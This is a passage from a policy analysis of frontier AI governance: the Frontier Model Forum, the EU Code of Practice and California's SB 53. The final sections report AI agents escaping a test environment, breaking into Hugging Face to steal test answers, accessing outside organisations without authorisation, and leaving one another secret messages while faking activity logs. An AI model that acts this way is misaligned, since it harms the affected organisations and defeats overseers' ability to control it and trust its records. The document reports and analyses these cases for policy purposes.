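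Guston's boundary organizations sit between science and politics, whereas the Forum's members are companies. But one of the workshop's cases, the Health Effects Institute, sat between a regulator and the car industry. On the most generous reading, the Forum likewise sits between the developers, who have much of the technical knowledge, and governments.

The Forum does well at supporting shared objects, meaning tools that both developers and regulators can use. The AI Safety Fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions from the biosecurity group SecureBio that tests whether a model can help troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. A developer can use the test to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, and a regulator can use it to check the developer's conclusion. Developers, regulators and academics all have access to it.

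Guston also describes "standardized packages", which change how people work on both sides of the boundary. The Forum's newest product, a method for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking, might become one. The Forum released it in November 2026 and described it in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Assessors score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compared the method to CVSS, the scale security teams use to rate software flaws. This first version is open for public comment until December 21, and the Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings.

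The evidence that the Forum brings together people from both worlds is mixed. It convenes biosafety experts from inside and outside its member firms, and Meserole, who moved from a think tank to an industry body, is a plausible mediator. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the Forum hosted a panel on aligning safety frameworks whose speakers included Joslyn Barnhart, who co-wrote the 2023 white paper that defined frontier models. But government officials have no standing role in the Forum comparable to the companies' seats. The advisory board would have been the obvious place for them.

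The Forum does not meet the criterion of **separate accountability**. Its members fund its operations and fill its board, and no government, university or research group has formal power to appoint its directors, set its agenda or withhold its budget. The Health Effects Institute is an example of an organization that meets this criterion.

| | Health Effects Institute (as of 2000) | Frontier Model Forum |
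|---|---|---|
| Founding advocates | An engine company's vice president and an official of the Environmental Protection Agency | Four AI developers |
| Money | About $3 million a year each from the agency and the car industry | $3 million in fiscal 2025, from members' fees |
| Board | Independent directors, whom both sponsors approve | One representative per member company |
| Checks on research | A separate committee reviews finished studies and publishes its critique with them | No comparable committee in its published governance |

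The Forum does not meet the criterion merely because officials would ignore it if its work were poor. The same is true of every lobby group in Washington, so a criterion that counted this informal accountability to governments would exclude almost nobody. The AI Safety Fund came closer to meeting it while outside donors shared the cost and an outside institute managed the Fund. The Fund was the part of the Forum's work that most resembled a boundary organization, and it moved closer to the companies when the Forum took over its management.

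Guston expected science and politics to intrude on each other in a boundary organization, so the intrusion of politics on science did not worry him. *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making* is more pessimistic and predicts that politicized science is the more likely result. The Forum gives some reason for that pessimism, because it answers to only one set of principals and so nothing keeps it balanced between science and politics.

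The history of the Health Effects Institute suggests why the Forum turned out differently. In 1977 Congress required carmakers to prove that their products did not threaten public health, and the regulator did not trust industry research. Carmakers therefore had a strong reason to pay for studies they could not control. AI developers had no such legal burden in July 2023. Independence also has drawbacks. A 1993 National Academy of Sciences review found that the institute's research was of high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness, which would be a serious weakness in a field where an evaluation can be out of date within months.

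### Following the guidance on safety frameworks

The Forum's guidance on safety frameworks is a useful case because legislators and EU officials were writing rules on the same subject at the same time. The Forum first published issue briefs on what a framework should contain, how to set thresholds and how to classify tests. From April 2025, it published a series of technical reports on capability assessments, risk thresholds, safeguards and third-party assessments. It presented the report on capability assessments as a snapshot of current industry practice, so much of that report's content came from companies.

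The Forum's annual report overstates its contribution when it claims a "key role in pioneering" these frameworks. METR and Anthropic developed such frameworks first, and the Forum's technical reports started two months after the Seoul deadline. The Forum may have made a more modest contribution by helping companies refine and compare their frameworks.

Five of the six companies whose policies contained all nine of METR's elements are Forum members, and the sixth is G42. Amazon is the only member whose policy did not contain all nine. The Forum's influence could explain this pattern, but selection would produce much the same one, because the Forum only admits companies that have published safety guidelines and can halt a release.

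The Frontier Model Forum lists four submissions to US officials: on draft guidance about the misuse of models (September 2024), on chemical and biological models (December 2024), on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan (March 2025) and on a draft standard for testing AI (September 2025). The Forum's published record contains no evidence that anyone took this advice. Its annual report does not name any law, official standard or clause of the EU code that adopted the Forum's guidance, though the Forum had every reason to mention one.

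The Forum may still have influence, but it would be hard to isolate, because the member companies also comment on rules under their own names and the Forum's guidance draws on their practice. If a passage in a law resembled one in a Forum report, the drafters could have taken it from the Forum, from a member's policy or from METR.

### The case for a go-between, and the critics' reply

The best argument for the Forum concerns antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may agree on or tell each other. When one developer discovers a jailbreak that works on every developer's models, the public is safer if its rivals hear about it quickly. But antitrust authorities are supposed to be suspicious of regular private exchanges between the largest firms in an industry. Ball (2025) argued in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers risk breaking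 the law if they share safety information directly, so a third party has to arrange it.

The Forum wrote its information-sharing agreement to address this problem. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine purposes for which members may use what they receive, such as improving safeguards or planning for incidents. The Forum reports that sharing has led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it gives no example that an outsider could check. Governments were supposed to take part from the beginning, but nearly three years after its founding, the Forum was still "exploring" how to include them.

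In April 2026 Bloomberg's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors who train cheaper models on the outputs of American ones. This use of the Forum is less obviously in the public interest. The companies call the copying a national security risk, and a copied model with weaker safeguards could well be one. According to Bloomberg's source, US officials estimate that the copying also costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. An agreement to share information "for safety and security purposes" can therefore also protect its members from cheaper rivals, and only the Forum's board, which those members appoint, is in a position to object.

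Critics immediately saw the conflict of interest. In *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI* (2023), Dupré called the Forum "mostly symbolic" and pointed out that its founders were for-profit companies with a financial incentive to keep releasing products, and that no government could enforce the Forum's rules with fines or other sanctions.

The complaint about sanctions applies more strongly to the Forum's guidance on when a model is too dangerous to release than to its information sharing. A company under commercial pressure has a reason to ignore the guidance. Sharing depends on trust, and a company that expects a penalty for reporting a weakness will report fewer of them. The conflict of interest affects both kinds of work. Ball's argument shows that rivals need an intermediary, but it does not remove the conflict, since he thought a government or a private governance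 body could fill that role. A body with a balanced board could also do so.

### Boundary organization, trade association or standard-setter

"Trade association" is the best of the three descriptions, though the Forum is an unusual one. Its legal form, funding and board all fit, as does some of its advice. In May 2026 it recommended that governments define reportable AI incidents narrowly, consult the companies that will have to report them, and allow enough time for thorough analysis. These suggestions are sensible, but they would also make compliance easier for its members. The Forum does try to influence policy, but it can truthfully say that it does not lobby, because US law generally does not count public comments and published advice as lobbying.

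The Frontier Model Forum pays outsiders to build tests that its members' models might fail, which few trade associations do. These tests are useful whatever one thinks of the Forum's board. The term "boundary organization" describes this work reasonably well, but it is a poor description of the Forum's governance. The government testing institutes have the opposite governance problem, since they answer to ministers and depend on companies only for access.

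The Forum writes down common practice and, with the jailbreak ratings, has begun to propose a common scale. It cannot require even its members to use one, so it is not yet much of a private standard-setter. In private regulator capture, firms gain control of the private body that oversees them. The Forum's member firms would not need to do this because they have controlled it from the start.

Three of the Forum's founders seem to agree that setting standards requires a different body. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a separate Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to a report in The Information relayed by Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It would be modeled on FINRA, the body through which American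 brokerage firms regulate themselves, but FINRA works under a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies had wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order to provide it failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, and they now plan to go ahead without it.

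## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union first passed a law with general duties, then appointed outside experts to write the detailed standards while companies commented. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. It presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Act does not specify which tests providers must run or how long they must spend on them.

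The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk, and its drafters assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have one. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way.

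### Drafts and drafters

The AI Office chose thirteen chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They ran four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical mitigation and governance. Yoshua Bengio chaired the technical mitigation group. Markus Anderljung, lead author of the white paper that defined frontier models, was a vice-chair of the governance group. Two other vice-chairs had worked at Britain's AISI, one as a co-founder, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. The drafters were financially independent of the developers, but many came from the same small field that had defined frontier models and developed the tests for them.

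The AI Office received 427 submissions before drafting began, then 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The drafts appeared in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on July 10, 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). The final text came ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

The signatories include Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the Commission's list as quoted in part by the website AI for Less Suffering. Anthropic also signed. Meta refused, according to Gulf Today's *Google joins EU code for powerful AI models rebuffed by Meta* (2025). Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI code of practice*. xAI signed only the Safety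 and Security chapter, which suggests that it objected mainly to the other chapters.

### What the code took from company frameworks

The chapter's central requirement is that each signatory write a "Safety and Security Framework", a kind of document that developers had already invented. The framework must name risks, set levels of danger and describe the safeguards for each level.

The drafters could have taken the code's sequence (identify a risk, analyse it, decide whether it is acceptable, reduce it if not) from international risk-management standards, which usually follow the same steps, so the resemblance doesn't prove that they copied the companies. *Safety frameworks and standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compared company frameworks with such standards and found both convergence and divergence. Marta Ziosi was a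 vice-chair of the code's working group on risk assessment, and she probably knew both sources well.

Capability thresholds came more clearly from the companies. The table compares the final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, with the elements that METR looked for in company policies.

| Subject | In company policies | Added by the code |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of danger | Thresholds that each company chose, in most policies | Levels must be measurable, include one the model has not reached and allow a safety margin |
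| Stopping | Conditions for halting release or development, in most policies | Signatories proceed only if risks are acceptable, and withdraw or recall a model if necessary |
| Testing | Tests that draw out a model's full ability, in seven of twelve policies | Testers must at least match the skill of likely attackers |
| Reporting | Not among METR's nine elements | The AI Office receives the full framework and a report on each model |
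| Incidents | Not among METR's nine elements | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside evaluation | Not among METR's nine elements | Required before release, with two exceptions |

Companies still define their own risk tiers, but every signatory now has to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale hacking; and harmful manipulation. These closely match the four dangerous capabilities in the 2023 white paper, including manipulation, which Biden's executive order left out.

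Signing the code did not necessarily change a company's public policy. In a December 2025 comparison, METR found no conditions for halting development in xAI's policy, five months after the final code had called for them. xAI may have given the AI Office a fuller document, since the code only requires signatories to publish summaries, and only where necessary.

### The dispute over external evaluation

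According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, the first draft asked signatories to "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office or outside evaluators. Companies objected to the second draft over cost and secrecy. Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025) argued that letting evaluators ask for engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access went far beyond industry norms. Google's *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* warned that mandatory third-party risk assessments could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks.

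The third draft still required a company to obtain an independent external assessment before putting a model on the market, unless it could deem the model "sufficiently safe". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised much of the draft but welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves.

Microsoft then argued that the Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing, because *Recital 114* in its preamble refers to "internal or independent external testing". In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, it added that qualified assessors were scarce and that there was no settled way to judge their work. It wanted the code to encourage external assessment only if the model posed new risks, the company lacked the expertise to assess them and it could find a qualified assessor. Large developers would rarely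 admit to lacking expertise, so this would have excused most of the companies the chapter was written for. Project DISCO, an industry blog, went further and said that the Act's negotiators had "explicitly rejected" mandatory external assessments.

The legal argument has some force, but a company that thinks the code exceeds the Act can decline to sign. The shortage of assessors is a better objection. Interface, a European think tank, replied that requiring outside assessment would help create a market for assessors. It proposed making such assessment the default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found nobody qualified.

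Bengio's reported answers were about the draft as a whole. In February 2025 he rejected some of the criticism and expected pressure "to dilute or even eliminate the AI Act" (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Bengio, leading drafter of EU code of practice for AI models*). He also said that the code should create a level playing field among developers. That is a reasonable defence of mandatory outside testing, because paying for it puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its rivals have to pay too. By May he was more conciliatory and treated a critical American letter as helpful suggestions (Hersey, 2025, *US critique of EU's AI code of practice is helpful*).

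The final text moved external evaluation from a commitment of its own to an appendix, but it is still a requirement. A company can skip it in two cases:

- The new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, meaning one that was on the market before the chapter appeared or has since passed the full assessment. Apart from minor increases, the new model must not score higher on tests of general or dangerous ability, so a flagship that clearly beats its predecessor should not qualify.
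- The company searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Twenty business days is four weeks, so the outcome is much closer to Interface's proposal than to Microsoft's. The code also gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. AISI had four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch. That test was a separate arrangement, but if four days is typical, companies will have to change their release schedules to follow the code.

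The Code also went against Microsoft's position on access after release. Signatories must give outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. Signatories normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

The weak point is who counts as a qualified, independent evaluator. The company picks the evaluator and explains its choice to the AI Office. In June 2026 the AI Office was still asking experts what standards evaluators should meet. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) scheduled a workshop on the question for July 15, less than three weeks before enforcement began.

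### Softer rules or firmer promises

Critics say that companies weakened the rules meant to bind them. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* accused a few American companies of pressing the Commission to put their interests above the views of 1,000 participants. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reported that two campaign groups similarly accused developers of having advantages in the drafting.

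The drafts support part of this charge. The third draft included a commitment not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities. The final text lists non-retaliation as one of several examples of a "healthy risk culture". The third draft also set a minimum security standard for model weights, strong enough to stop well-resourced non-state attackers. The final text lets each company define which attackers it is defending against, but the company must include both outsiders and insiders, and must either adopt a long list of protections or justify alternatives. In February, Microsoft had asked for less prescriptive security rules.

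The Code's scope also narrowed. Eunews (2025) reported that legislators who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, to protest that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary". The final text only partly addresses their objection. Signatories must consider such risks when drawing up their lists of risks, but discrimination and privacy are not among the four risks they must assess in every case.

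Others see a government turning promises into obligations. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) calls the code the first major effort to make high-level AI safety principles enforceable. The best example is the promise to stop. Nobody could penalise a company for breaking the one it made at Seoul, but signatories of the code make nearly the same promise to a regulator that can demand their evidence. Unlike the policy Anthropic adopted seven months later, the code has no explicit exception for cases where competitors are careless. However, companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and a company could try to reintroduce the exception in those criteria.

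The two readings compare the final code with different baselines. The code is weaker than its drafts in several places but stronger than what most companies had promised. The comparison with their earlier promises seems more useful for judging what developers now have to do, because no draft was ever in force. The drafts are more useful for judging influence, and they show that companies won many details but lost on external evaluation.

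Most of this looks like bargaining. Microsoft's papers are largely about cost, confidentiality and the Act's legal limits, and contain little about what makes a model dangerous. An exception is harmful manipulation, which Microsoft wanted removed from the list of mandatory risks. It argued that manipulation depends on how a product uses a model and is hard to measure in the model alone. The drafters kept it on the list. If developers now build tests for manipulation because the code lists it, that would be evidence that the state is changing what companies measure, as co-production requires.

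### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

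The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff that July, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The drafters of the safety chapter had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and recruit as aggressively as AISI.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that more than thirty providers received requests. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, concluded that the office expects companies to have signed the code or found another way to comply with its three chapters. If so, the voluntary code is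 becoming the standard even for companies that rejected it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have attracted the most attention. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, reported that the AI Office questioned both companies about the summer's incidents, in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model accessed three outside organisations without authorisation. The office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen said that the requests covered security, monitoring and external evaluation, so official questions now cover the clause that Microsoft wanted to make optional.

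The Commission has also threatened stronger measures. On September 11 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

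Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that OpenAI's agent escaped from a test environment, whereas the Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market. The code asks signatories to manage risks during development too, so by signing it OpenAI may have promised more than the Commission can enforce under the Act.

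## California's SB 53: company safety frameworks made a legal duty

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state seek penalties if they break it, whereas the European code asks for a framework only from companies that sign it. In the act's findings, as published by AGORA, legislators wrote that major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. By the test set out earlier, this is unusually direct evidence that the company documents came first and the law drew on them.

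State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed his first, much more demanding bill.

### SB 1047 and the veto

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September hearing, summarises what the earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and the bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked compliance under standards from a new state Board of Frontier Models. Penalties would have reached 10 percent of a model's compute cost for a first offence and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million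 for a model at the bill's $100 million cost threshold.

Developers disagreed about the bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom in August 2024 that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", according to TechYes. The amendments had replaced possible criminal penalties with civil ones and narrowed the attorney general's powers. OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill, according to Mission Local, and eight California members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns it addressed were "hypothetical". Yoshua Bengio was among the researchers who backed it.

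Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in late September. Besides his point about small models, he objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to large models even for basic tasks. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". SB 53 has some of the same faults, since it also selects models by training compute and ignores where people use them. The bills differ more in what they require of covered developers, so the weight of those duties probably mattered more than Newsom implied in his veto message.

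### Trust but verify

Newsom then requested a report from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) appeared in June 2025 and recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The state would draw on companies' expertise and require them to publish information about their models, while independent parties checked their safety claims. The report favoured whistleblower protections, outside evaluations and a system for reporting harmful incidents, but did not endorse any bill.

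Bommasani and colleagues considered the science of AI evaluation immature, so they counted history, simulations and reasoned prediction as evidence alongside observed harm. This standard is looser than the one the veto message seemed to set, but it is sensible for dangers that nobody wants to see happen before acting. It also made a law easier to defend before any AI disaster had happened.

The report's reviewers included Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who were then helping to write the EU code. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, according to the author list of the study by Ziosi and others.

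### How the audit requirement came and went

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On July 8, 2025, Senator Scott Wiener amended it to add transparency duties based on the expert report, and he announced the change the next day in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed further amendments in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis for the July 16 hearing. One would have required developers, starting in 2030, to hire outside auditors every year to check whether they had followed their own safety protocols. The delay was meant to give the small auditing industry time to grow.

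By early September the bill no longer required the audits. The committee's second analysis attributes this and many other changes to an effort "to address opposition concerns", and *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

| Subject | Bill in July 2025 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
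| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Release of a model that would pose a catastrophic risk | Developer must publish its reasons | No such duty |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it results in death or injury |
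| Casualties that count as catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Only the last change made the law stricter. The audits would not have started for more than four years, so dropping them saved companies little in the short term. Opponents may have cared more about the precedent.

The removal left SB 53 relying much more on trust than on verification. According to the advocacy group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the law has no systematic way to check compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

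California returned to audits a year later with SB 813, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney that establishes a framework for independent audits of AI systems (Ramos, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The legislature had passed it by August 31, 2026 (MLex, *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks*), and Newsom signed it in September.

### Supporters and opponents

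By September 2025, more than fifty groups and companies had registered support for SB 53 with the committee. They included AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute, but also labour unions, children's advocates and the University of California. In a statement released by Senator Scott Wiener, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell complained that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops.

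Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the list. In its letter, Anthropic argued that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed. It also criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, a bill Amodei had thought worth passing on balance a year earlier. Without SB 53, Anthropic warned, competition could give companies "growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes.

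Five months after SB 53 passed, Anthropic made its promises to pause depend on what its competitors do. The law requires those competitors to disclose similar information, but it sets no minimum for safeguards, so it could do little about the pressure Anthropic described.

Two industry bodies, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed the bill. Three other trade groups, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Their joint letter called a $1 million fine excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also objected to the revenue threshold, arguing that small companies such as DeepSeek can build powerful models. The report by Newsom's experts had likewise cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's general characteristics.

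OpenAI's position is harder to establish. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that OpenAI opposed, but no frontier developer appears on the committee's list of opponents. OpenAI could have objected through a trade group or in private, so its absence from the list does not mean that it was neutral.

The Senate gave the bill final approval on September 13 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Newsom signed it on September 29.

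### What the statute requires

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It gives no start date for its main duties, so that date comes from California's default rule, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* explains. Several clauses mention January 1, 2027, but that date is for reports by state agencies.

**Who must comply.** A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a very powerful model and have only the lighter duties.

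A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The framework covers ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the company's internal use of its models, but the law sets no standards for any of them. According to the committee, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks, so a company could presumably write that it does not use outside assessors.

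**Release reports.** Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model when it releases it. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe the redactions where they can and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith.

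Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. They could be the most valuable information the law produces, because companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them. But the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may never learn what they contain.

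**Incident reports.** A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, and the office accepts reports confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

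SB 53 bars developers from punishing or silencing employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. One removed contractors, including the outside testers and auditors who might be the first to notice a problem.

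Other employees still have California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal acts. The expert report had pointed out that a company could violate its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 makes the whistleblower law more useful to these employees because it is now illegal for a large developer to violate its published framework.

A large developer that fails to publish or report, makes a banned statement or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, even though they also have to report incidents. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to €15 million.

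### One threshold in three documents

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Seoul commitments of 2024 and SB 53 all address what happens when a model becomes too dangerous.

| | OpenAI's policy | Seoul commitments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | OpenAI | Each signatory | Each large developer |
| What it measures | Ability to cause severe harm, at two levels | Severe risk from a model | Capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it |
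| What follows above it | Adequate safeguards before release, or during development at the higher level | No development or deployment if the risk stays too high | The developer applies whatever its own framework promises |
| Publication | OpenAI's choice | Promised | Compulsory, with redactions |
| Revision | OpenAI's choice | Each signatory's choice | Developer's choice, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days |
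| Penalty for a breach | None | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities. The developer must also describe how it applies safeguards, and how it reviews them when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. None of these requirements obliges a developer to withhold a model whose risk remains too high. SB 1047 would have done so, and the Seoul signatories had already promised to withhold such models.

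If a developer's framework promises to withhold such a model, SB 53 makes that promise enforceable, but the developer can still delete the promise. On a plain reading, a company could change its framework, release the model the next day and publish the change up to 30 days later. It would have to defend this in public, which might well deter a company that cares about its reputation.

Enforceable promises also give company lawyers a reason to recommend fewer and vaguer ones. In the law's second month, Anthropic weakened its promises to pause, but it gave competition as its reason, so the timing is only weak evidence of this effect. Anthropic also keeps legal requirements in separate documents, and a promise in a company's main policy may not be enforceable if the company designates a different document as its legal framework.

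### The law in use

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework four months after the law took effect. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, said at a hearing on August 10 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

The first prominent allegation of a violation came in February from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill. It claimed that OpenAI broke the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it had complied. The group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release (Fortune, 2026). The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, found the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires only that a company choose its own plan and then not violate it or lie about it. The attorney general's office said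 it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The dispute shows one difficulty with enforcing rules that companies write themselves. The company that drafts an ambiguous sentence is also the first to interpret it, and a court can correct the interpretation only if the attorney general sues.

A much more serious case followed in the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a hacking test. KQED reported that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) found it unclear whether the law required an incident report, even though the attack was an obvious candidate for one. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its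 developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition was the hardest to meet.

At the August hearing, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Later that month METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The evidence of deception is therefore stronger than when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, but catastrophic risk is still debatable.

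The July 2025 version of the bill would have been much more likely to cover the hack. It did not require that deception demonstrate a greater catastrophic risk, and it made loss of control reportable if somebody's property rights were damaged as a result. Legislators narrowed both definitions before the final vote, less than a year before the hack.

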